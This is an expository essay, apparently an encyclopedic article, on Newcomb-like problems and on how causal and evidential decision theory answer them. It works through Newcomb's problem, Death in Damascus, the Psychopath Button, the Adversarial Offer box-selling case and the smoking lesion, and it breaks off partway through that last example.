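# Newcomb-like problems and the limits of causal and evidential decision theory as models of agency

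## Newcomb's problem and the two theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The agent picks between two acts after a predictor has already predicted the choice and set the rewards accordingly. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the two theories of rational choice that philosophers most often contrast, give opposite answers. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years without settling which answer is right, but they have developed a family of related problems in which EDT, CDT or, in a few cases, both seem to give foolish answers.

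EDT and CDT are also models of agency, mathematical accounts of what it is to have beliefs and aims and to act on them. Critics doubt that either is a good model, partly because of the foolish answers they give to these problems and partly because both leave out learning.

### The problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it for readers of *Scientific American* in a long letter that makes up most of Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

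One of two boxes contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, in this situation and in others, has already predicted what the agent will do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing or predicted that the agent would decide randomly, such as by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this. Nozick suggested imagining the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Later writers usually call it "the predictor".

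Decision theorists describe such a situation with a few standard terms. An *act* is something the agent can do, here one-boxing or two-boxing. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as the opaque box's being full. An act and a state together fix an *outcome*. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in this problem it is simplest to let utility equal dollars. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The payoffs are then:

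| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two formulas for expected utility

Both theories base rational choice on expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use as weights.

The weights have to depend on the act somehow. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she has fun instead, she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. Whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With those probabilities as weights, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one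 of −0.6, so she should study.

EDT gets these weights from ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over the states S. P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, which equals P(S & A) divided by P(A). It is the credence the agent would have in S if it learned that it was going to do A. An agent who follows EDT therefore picks the act that would be the best news about the world.

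In Newcomb's problem one-boxing is splendid news. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. For two-boxing the figure is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The predictor doesn't have to be anything like this good for one-boxing to win:

| Accuracy of the predictor | One-boxing under EDT | Two-boxing under EDT |
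|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The break-even point is 50.05%, slightly better than guessing. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated it themselves. The calculation assumes that utility increases linearly with money, and as Nozick remarked in his letter, an agent who cared less about each extra dollar would have a different threshold.

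CDT ignores what the act indicates and counts only what the act brings about. The philosopher David Lewis gave the theory one of its standard forms in 1981. He used what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend, and fail to depend, on its present acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives his formula as

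EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses. P(K) is not conditional on the act. The agent asks how likely each causal set-up is, works out what the act would achieve in it, and takes the average.

The two dependency hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If it is full, one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxing would bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q. The values are $900,000 and $901,000 for an agent who is 90% sure the box is full, and $10,000 and $11,000 for one who is 99% sure it is empty. The predictor's accuracy therefore does not affect the comparison.

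Another way to write CDT is to replace P(S | A) in the EDT formula with P(S | do(A)). The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. A causal model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. P(S | do(A)) is the probability of S when somebody sets A from outside, rather than observing that A has happened. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is tossed and lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss because the result is evidence about the bias, but laying the coin on the table heads up leaves that probability unchanged. In the diagram, doing A means erasing every arrow that leads into A, fixing A's value, and following the remaining arrows to work out the effects.

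The usual diagram for Newcomb's problem has an earlier state of the agent's brain at the top, with one arrow to the prediction and another to the choice. Conditioning on one-boxing lets the agent reason back from the choice to the brain state and then forward to the prediction, so the million becomes likely. The do-operator removes the arrow from brain state to choice. No path then leads from the choice to the prediction, and the probability that the box is full stays at q under either act, as it does in Lewis's formula. The two versions of CDT are closely related because a causal model with its probabilities expresses a dependency hypothesis, and an agent who is unsure which model is right can average over several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the various forms of CDT agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

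CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on how the causal diagram is drawn. Wolfgang Spohn argues that CDT favours one-boxing on his diagram, which separates the decision from its execution. Most causal decision theorists keep the usual diagram and take both boxes.

### Dominance against conditional expected utility

Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between two principles, each of which seems indisputable on its own. The first is to maximise expected utility, using conditional probabilities as the weights. The second is dominance, which says to choose one act over another if its outcome is better in every state. Two-boxing dominates because it yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

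The example of the student with the exam shows that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. Not studying was better for her whether she passed or failed, but it was still the wrong choice because studying changes the chance of passing. An obvious repair is to allow dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning which act the agent chose would not change the probability of any state. Under this restriction, the dominance argument for two-boxing fails, because the states "full" and "empty" in Newcomb's problem are not independent of the acts. The states "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong" may be independent of the acts, but with those states neither act dominates. One-boxing does better if the prediction is correct ($1,000,000 against $1,000), and two-boxing does better if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against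 nothing).

Nozick considered this rule in his original essay and rejected it. He explained why with a story in the letter that Gardner printed. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a dominant gene for a painful disease that kills people in their middle thirties, and T did not. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man somewhat prefers academia to professional baseball, but he strongly prefers not to die young. He chooses baseball because choosing academia would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice has no effect on who his father was. Nozick concluded that a probabilistic link between acts and states is not enough to rule out dominance reasoning, and that what matters is whether the acts influence the states.

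He was cautious about how much the parallel showed. He wrote that anyone who uses a clear case to settle a difficult one must also explain why the difficult case is less clear, and that the explanation must not itself give a reason for deciding the two cases differently. One-boxers who compare the problem to one where the agent chooses first and the predictor sees the choice must meet the same requirement.

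The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers accept this. They expect to find the opaque box empty and still think it best to take both. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought two-boxers were hoping to outwit the Being, but Nozick found that reading too simple. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the two-boxer's attitude by comparing one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than the passengers in economy but not because of where they sit. Likewise, one-boxers end up richer because they were lucky enough to face a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, even though they took the smaller sum.

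The textbook also includes an argument of Nozick's that I would find the hardest for one-boxers to answer if only the agent's position mattered. In it, a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without having to ask.

### Which problems are Newcomb-like

The structure of Newcomb's problem is common, even though predictors with access to brain scans are science fiction. A *Newcomb-like problem* is a decision in which the act is evidence about a state of the world that the act does not cause. The prisoner's dilemma becomes one if the prisoners think alike. In one version, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets eight. If a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner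 will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confessing, because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, Gallow mentions other examples that need no partner. In one, a voter who goes to the polls gains evidence that like-minded people are going too, although one vote almost never changes a result. In another, a Calvinist resists a temptation, which is a sign that God has chosen her for heaven, but God made that choice long ago.

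Not everyone would accept these as Newcomb problems, because philosophers disagree about what the label covers. José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection, reserves it for decisions in which EDT and CDT make different recommendations. He argues that such decisions never arise in practice, because a realistic agent can gather all the readily available information about what the predictor foresaw before deciding. The act then gives no further evidence about the prediction, so P(S | A) equals P(S) and the theories agree. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, sets five conditions, one of which is that the agent is certain it will perform an act if and only if its brain was in the corresponding state beforehand. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the agent should regard its choice as *causing* the earlier prediction, so what they call Newcomb's problem isn't one by Joyce's definition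 or Bermúdez's. Gallow comments that newcomers will find this perplexing.

The definition by evidence and cause seems better to work with. If a predictor is right 50.02% of the time, the agent's choice is still very weak evidence about a box it cannot affect, and by the arithmetic above both theories favour two-boxing. They agree only because of the payoffs, so it would be odd to classify this case differently from one with a predictor who is right 50.06% of the time. A definition by disagreement would also exclude every problem in which EDT and CDT agree on an answer that looks wrong, and those are among the most interesting problems for anyone who doubts both theories. Bermúdez's argument is just as strong under the broader definition, where it becomes a claim about how often an agent's act actually gives it new information.

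### How philosophers divide

Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible, and five proposed to cheat.

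Professional philosophers lean the other way, though not by much. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which invited 7,685 philosophers and received 1,785 complete responses. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of these respondents answered the question on Newcomb's problem, with 39.0% accepting or leaning towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one. Nearly all the rest gave some other answer. The remaining 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists were much less divided. A breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows 73% choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one, though only 48 of them answered. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-boxing, or people who already like CDT may be the ones who go into decision theory.

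### What a model of agency is for

A model of agency is a mathematical description of an idealised agent. It specifies the agent's beliefs, values and available acts, and a rule for choosing an act based on them. EDT and CDT both represent beliefs as credences and values as utilities, and their rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. People use such models for different purposes, and what we can conclude from an absurd verdict depends on the purpose.

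Philosophers mostly treat the two theories as standards of rational choice. A standard sorts choices into correct and incorrect ones, even if no agent ever works through the formula. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a standard from a procedure for making decisions. It also notes that the usual principles concern ideal agents in ideal circumstances and are too demanding for human beings. The fact that nobody could do the calculations is therefore no objection to either theory. An absurd verdict is a direct counterexample, because the theory amounts to the claim that its verdicts are correct. If decision theory is supposed to cover every possible decision, this holds even when the example is far-fetched. The defender has to argue that the verdict is not absurd, as two-boxers do, or that the case as described is not a genuine choice.

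A descriptive model of human behavior should predict what people do, even when it is absurd. Its verdict about alien predictors that nobody will ever meet matters very little, but a wrong forecast of who turns out to vote might be reason to reject it. The split over Newcomb's problem is also a small piece of data about behavior. If one-boxers and two-boxers understand the story in the same way and both want the money, neither theory's formula describes them all.

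The model can also serve as a design, for a machine or for the habits that a person tries to acquire. How much an absurd verdict counts against a design depends on how often the agent will face cases of that kind and how much it will lose in them, so a designer may reasonably accept a terrible answer to a problem that never comes up. The designer also chooses at a different time from the agent. If a predictor will inspect the finished agent before filling the boxes, the design causally influences what goes into them, and an agent built to one-box will leave with the million. A defender of CDT can therefore hold that two-boxing is the right act and still, by CDT's own standard, decline to build an agent that two-boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position of this kind, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box although the act of one-boxing is irrational.

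## Where causal decision theory gives answers that look wrong

### Why two-boxers are not rich

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reports that one-boxers taunt two-boxers like him with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Everyone who plays wants only money, and everyone knows beforehand that one-boxers nearly always end up far richer. One-boxers argue that a way of choosing can't be the rational one if it foreseeably leaves its followers poorer than the followers of some other way.

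Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so taking it alone would have left them with nothing. They missed out on the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis took this idea from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published one of the first versions of CDT in 1978. They concluded that someone who predicts behavior very well and wants to reward irrational people can do so. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because the irrational act does not put the money in the box.

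James Joyce reverses the taunt "Why aren't you rich?" by having Rachel, who took both boxes, ask Irene, who took one, why she passed up the extra thousand. Irene answers by asking why Rachel isn't rich. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) quotes Joyce's comment that Irene has changed the subject. Rachel knows why she isn't rich and was asking about the thousand.

Lewis did not think his reply settled the matter. He asked whether one-boxers must at least concede that a predictor can arrange for rational people to do badly, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave the million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign of the million, so EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing is a sign of the million and also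 brings an extra thousand, so EDT recommends that. If EDT rates the two equally, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and the extra thousand breaks the tie. Every version of the story therefore contradicts itself. A predictor can impoverish followers of CDT even after giving them full warning, but it can do this to followers of EDT only by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff, because each side could consistently keep its view.

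Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to resolve the dispute by tying an agent's beliefs about causation to the evidence that its acts provide. He proposes that agents should take one box in the most supernatural versions of the problem and follow CDT in realistic ones. Few two-boxers will see this as a compromise, since they are surest of their answer when it is explicitly stipulated that the choice does not affect the box's contents.

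Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, accuse two-boxers of assuming what they need to prove. A predictor could pay people for following the rule "choose the act that comes first in the alphabet", but this wouldn't make the rule rational, because we already know that it does badly nearly everywhere else. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays anyone it expects to take one box, regardless of how they reach that decision. Two-boxers can't explain away the one-boxers' money by calling one-boxing irrational, because whether it is irrational is what's in dispute.

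The taunt "why ain't you rich?" takes for granted that the average winnings of people who choose in a certain way measure how rational the choice is. CDT instead evaluates a choice by what this agent could have got from the boxes in front of her. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that rationality is indicated by the wealth an agent creates in the long run, which may differ from the wealth she has. Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out that two-boxers have their own taunt, "why ain't you richer?", but they think missing out in either way makes a choice absurd, as an event in a comedy is absurd, without making it irrational.

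A thousand dollars is still a pleasant sum to leave with, which may be why two-boxing doesn't strike everyone as mad. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, replaces the prizes with pain. His short play opens with a Professor Causey showing a possible donor round a research building. Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting a shock. He explains that he does it to reduce the number and strength of the shocks he gets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether that person will touch it, and then runs one of two programs:

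| | Program A (outlet predicted a touch) | Program B (outlet predicted no touch) |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | Regular shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Slightly worse shock, delivered remotely | Nothing |

Touching is better in both columns, and the outlet's program is already fixed when Causey decides, so he touches every outlet he passes. The scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. The cats in the building learn to stay away after one shock. The first-year students, who haven't yet taken his advanced course in CDT, don't touch the outlets and are unharmed.

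The structure is the same as in Newcomb's problem, but it is much harder to describe Causey as making the best of bad luck. Elga lists three replies a defender of CDT could give. First, a person like Causey typically gets a shock whatever he does, so he is right to choose the milder one. Second, perhaps he ought to become someone who leaves outlets alone, or find another job, but CDT can recommend both. Third, the outlets look just like ordinary ones, so readers may be judging him as if they were. A simple calculation supports the third reply. Suppose the remote shock is a tenth worse than the regular one and Causey is sure that a scanning outlet would be running program A. If he thinks there is even a 10% chance that the outlet is an ordinary one, CDT recommends not touching it.

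Elga's play also has a second professor, who follows EDT and looks just as foolish in a choice that Elga considers the same except for superficial details. Elga does not conclude that CDT is wrong, but conjectures that our intuitions about at least one of the professors are mistaken. He says that a defender of either theory needs to explain why the opposite intuition is tempting.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

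Two-boxers can say that the predictor rewards the wrong people. In a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact psychological copy, nobody is handing out rewards for irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which the two sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's winnings are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
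| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. CDT again rates defecting $1,000 higher than cooperating, however likely the agent thinks the copy is to cooperate. She defects, the copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000 when each could have had $1 million. She knows that the copy thinks exactly as she does, so she can be sure they will choose alike, but the CDT calculation still includes outcomes in which they choose differently.

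A defender of CDT will accept this verdict too, because the agent cannot influence what her copy does in the other room. The copy defects, so she would have got nothing by cooperating. Even in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people who each choose rationally can end up worse off than two who don't, and replacing the partner with a copy doesn't change what either can bring about.

This is consistent, but I find it harder to accept than the corresponding reply about the predictor. Two agents with perfect insight into each other each fail to collect a million dollars, although nobody is working against them. An agent who could bind herself before the copying would have a good causal reason to commit to cooperating, because the copy would inherit the commitment. If she gets the chance a minute after the copying, under CDT she should decline it.

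### Death in Damascus

In all the cases so far, one act has better consequences in every state, so CDT at least gives a firm answer. Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which it doesn't. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) reprints their version of an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

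Gibbard and Harper make this into a decision by supposing that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead on the basis of very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in, and he knows this. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and suppose that the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city he chooses. To CDT, the value of staying in Damascus is 100 times his credence that the book says Aleppo, and the value of going to Aleppo is 100 times his credence that it says Damascus. If he begins with a hunch that the book says Damascus, his deliberation might run like this:

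| What the man expects to do | Credence that the book says Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has no idea yet | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Go to Aleppo, which looked better | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus, which now looks better | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Go to Aleppo after all | 90% | 90 | 10 |

He can keep changing his mind like this all night. Under CDT, he may not treat his choice as influencing the book, but he may use everything he believes about the book, and those beliefs change whenever he learns something about his own intentions. EDT avoids this problem because it gives both cities a value of 10 from the start.

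Philosophers have tried to help the man with the idea of ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT's calculation once the agent assumes she will make it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who is sure she will take one box expects to find the million in it, so she would do better by taking both. In the Damascus problem, neither city is a ratifiable choice. Harper suggested that the man toss a coin. If he plans to do that, and the book's compiler could not foresee how the coin would land, then the book is equally likely to name either city, both are worth 50, and he has no reason to change his plan. But Paul Weirich had already described a version in which Death would know that the man had randomized and would find him wherever he was, which leaves the man with no ratifiable option. Armendt regards such penalties for randomizing as restrictive,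 but he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options that were not in it.

In the 1980s, Brian Skyrms proposed a different repair, which treats deliberation as a process that takes time. At each moment, the agent uses its current credences to calculate the value CDT assigns to each act. It then becomes somewhat more confident that it will perform the acts whose value exceeds its current overall expectation, adjusts its beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. If the adjustments are gradual enough, the man in Damascus does not swing back and forth but settles where he thinks each city is equally likely, both as his destination and as the entry in the book. The two acts then have the same value, so his calculations give him no reason to adjust further. In Newcomb's problem, the same process leads to taking both boxes, because leaving the thousand behind never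 looks better, however confident the agent becomes that it will take both.

Frank Arntzenius and Joyce each built a version of CDT on this process, and such versions are often called deliberational CDT. Arntzenius has the process end in a mixed decision, which gives each act a probability, while Joyce has it end in a tie, where the agent may pick any of the tied acts. Joyce also requires the agent to consider any free and relevant information before acting, including what its own inclinations reveal. This requirement rules out acting on the first line of the table above.

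This seems good enough for Death in Damascus. The two cities are alike, and nobody has a strong intuition that one of them is the right choice, so there was little to object to apart from the wavering. But Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, complain that the traditional solutions are unstable, and they consider similar problems fatal to both CDT and EDT.

### The Psychopath Button

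Andy Egan sharpened the objection in 2007 by describing unstable problems in which one act seems plainly right. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press such a button. Most people who hear the story think Paul should not press the button.

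Suppose not pressing the button is worth 0 to Paul, a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and his own death is worth −90. Suppose also that 90% of the people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 2% of those who wouldn't. If p is Paul's current credence that he is a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p. While Paul expects not to press, p is 2% and pressing is worth 8, so CDT recommends pressing. If he decides to press, p rises to 90% and pressing is worth −80, so CDT recommends not pressing. Once he decides against it, p falls back to 2% and CDT recommends pressing again. EDT recommends not pressing, because it values pressing at −80 and not pressing at 0.

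Neither act is ratifiable, so ratifiability alone gives Paul no advice, but deliberational CDT does. Pressing and refraining are equally good when p is 10%, and with these numbers p reaches 10% when Paul thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he will press. At that point he has no reason to change his mind in either direction, so he stops wavering. But because the acts are tied, he may do either, and if he presses, he probably kills himself. A mixed decision isn't much better. If pressing remains as strong a sign of psychopathy as before, people who press with probability 1/11 average about −7.3, while people who never press get 0. Deliberational CDT no longer tells Paul to press, but it still permits him to, so it doesn't answer Egan's objection that pressing is irrational.

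The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers another answer, that decision theory might recommend a state of indecision here without recommending either act. A follower of CDT can't settle on pressing the button or on leaving it alone, because deciding either way makes the other option look better. Indecision leads to sensible behavior in this case, since an undecided person usually doesn't press the button. But it could kill Paul if the machine went off by itself unless he switched it off, and only psychopaths would let it run.

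Armendt thinks that CDT needs no repair. He discusses another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but she knows that a certain brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to miss. Egan says that it is irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and that CDT recommends such a choice to Mary. Armendt denies that it does. When CDT endorses shooting, Mary believes that she has no lesion and that she would hit. Once she has concluded from her inclination to shoot that she would miss, CDT endorses not shooting. Armendt thinks that Egan applies CDT's earlier recommendation to a later decision, when Mary's beliefs have changed.

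This answers Egan's general charge, since CDT never tells anyone to do what she expects, at that moment, to turn out worse. But it doesn't give Mary or Paul a lasting reason to refrain, because as soon as they decide not to act, they become confident again that acting would turn out well. Pressing the button seems wrong because Paul can foresee that once he decides to press, he will expect pressing to turn out worse, and CDT gives that foresight no weight unless he is already inclined to press.

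*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT against the button case, but acknowledges that such cases have led many philosophers to modify or abandon the theory.

### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

A follower of CDT might shrug at all this on the ground that nobody will ever meet Newcomb's predictor or Egan's button. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a problem that somebody would have a reason to set up. They call it Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 75%. The buyer cares only about the average amount of money he makes, and for now he has no way to randomize that she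 can't predict. His net gains are:

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences that she predicted B1, B2 and no purchase, where p1 + p2 + p0 = 1. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so his credence that it contains money is p0 + p2. Likewise, his credence that B2 contains money is p0 + p1. These credences sum to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 1/2 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, while buying nothing is worth $0. He should therefore buy a box under CDT, whatever his credences are.

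The seller calculates differently. Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money only if her prediction was wrong, which has a probability of 25%. She receives $1 and pays out an average of 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, so she gains and he loses an average of $0.25 per sale. The buyer knows this too, and once he has paid, he thinks his box is probably empty. But the 25% is conditional on his buying that particular box, and a buyer who follows CDT uses the unconditional probability he has before choosing. A buyer who follows EDT uses the conditional probability and buys nothing.

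Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can make money with any accuracy above 50%, because she can adjust the amount in the boxes. If she is right 55% of the time, for example, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, but the seller makes $0.055 on average.

A second version, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He knows that if the sale goes ahead he will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday he judges that purchase as he would anyone else's, and expects it to lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, though he could have kept all his money by saying no on both days. A Dutch book is a set of deals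 that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that rational agents must maximize expected utility, which makes it awkward for causal theorists to dismiss this one.

People are fairly predictable, which weakens the causal theorist's obvious reply that the seller couldn't predict the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has the source code, she can predict him perfectly. A buyer with a coin that she can't predict could choose a box at random and would then make $0.50 on average. But under CDT he never strictly prefers tossing the coin to choosing for himself, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also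 follows CDT, and he loses money. The seller could also watch for coin-tossing and empty the boxes whenever she sees it, in which case CDT recommends against tossing the coin.

The repairs proposed for Death in Damascus don't help either. If the seller fills no box when she predicts that the buyer will randomize, no option is ratifiable. Deliberation doesn't help because the proof that some box is worth at least $0.50 holds for any credences, including those the buyer would have after deliberating for as long as he liked. Buying nothing is therefore never even tied for best. Deliberational CDT at least allows Paul to do the sensible thing in the button case, but it doesn't allow the buyer to do so here.

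Another defence, which covers only the version with the opt-out, is that followers of CDT also change their minds over time in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines them, they would pay to commit themselves to one-boxing, but afterwards they take both boxes. Most decision theorists don't hold this against CDT, because by then the agent has lost its influence over what goes into the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. A modified CDT that made the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have bound himself to on Monday would save him the $0.20, but it would not help with the original offer, which involves only one decision.

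In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon replies to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater, a close relative of the problem. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes with $100 between them, and a predictor has tried to put the money in the box that the agent won't take. Under CDT, one of the boxes is worth at least $50, but most people would take the envelope. Solomon thinks that they are averse to risk, and that causal theorists can respond as they already do to other cases of risk aversion, either by adopting a version of CDT that permits it or by explaining the intuition away.

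This could also explain why a buyer would turn down the seller's boxes, but it wouldn't protect him for long. A seller who is right 99% of the time can put $50 in each box that she expects him to leave. By his own calculation, at least one of the boxes then offers an even or better chance of gaining $49 against a risk of losing $1. Even a cautious buyer would probably accept that, and she would still make an average of $0.50 on each sale. The boxes are a bad purchase because the buyer loses money on average, and a buyer who enjoyed gambling would lose just as much.

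A more promising change is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each state. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might consider several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each act by the distribution on which it does worst. Each box then looks like a probable loss of $1, and he buys nothing. This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. The same rule would stop Paul from pressing the button if one of his distributions made it likely enough that he was a psychopath. However, an agent who follows this rule will turn down many ordinary favorable bets, and the rule leaves open which distributions the agent should consider.

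### The verdicts that defenders accept

Causal theorists generally accept taking both boxes, defecting against the copy and touching Causey's outlets. In each case the act has better consequences in every state that the agent can't influence, and a theory that advised against it would no longer be recognizable as CDT. Causal theorists can still argue about why these verdicts look bad.

Most causal theorists would rather not be committed to pressing the button, buying a box or paying to cancel the sale. None of these acts is better in every state, so a causal theorist can try to avoid them without giving up two-boxing. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either, and that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against it. That may be true of the button, where the objection is mainly an intuition about what Paul should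 do. But the seller's boxes do add something, because the buyer could have kept his dollar by walking away, whereas a two-boxer could not have got the million, which was never in the box.

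## Where evidential decision theory gives answers that look wrong

### The smoking lesion

EDT recommends against buying the seller's boxes or pressing Paul's button, because it considers what an act indicates as well as what it causes. But its recommendations look wrong when a harmless act is a sign of something terrible.

The standard example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Brian Skyrms's work in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion (a gene, in some versions) gives people an urge to smoke and also tends to give them a fatal cancer, which is the only reason smokers die of cancer more often than other people. Ruth, who doesn't know whether she has the lesion, is deciding whether to smoke. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get the cancer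 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time.

Suppose that 1,000 people in Ruth's world divide like this:

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 90 | 10 |
| Don't have the lesion | 90 | 810 |
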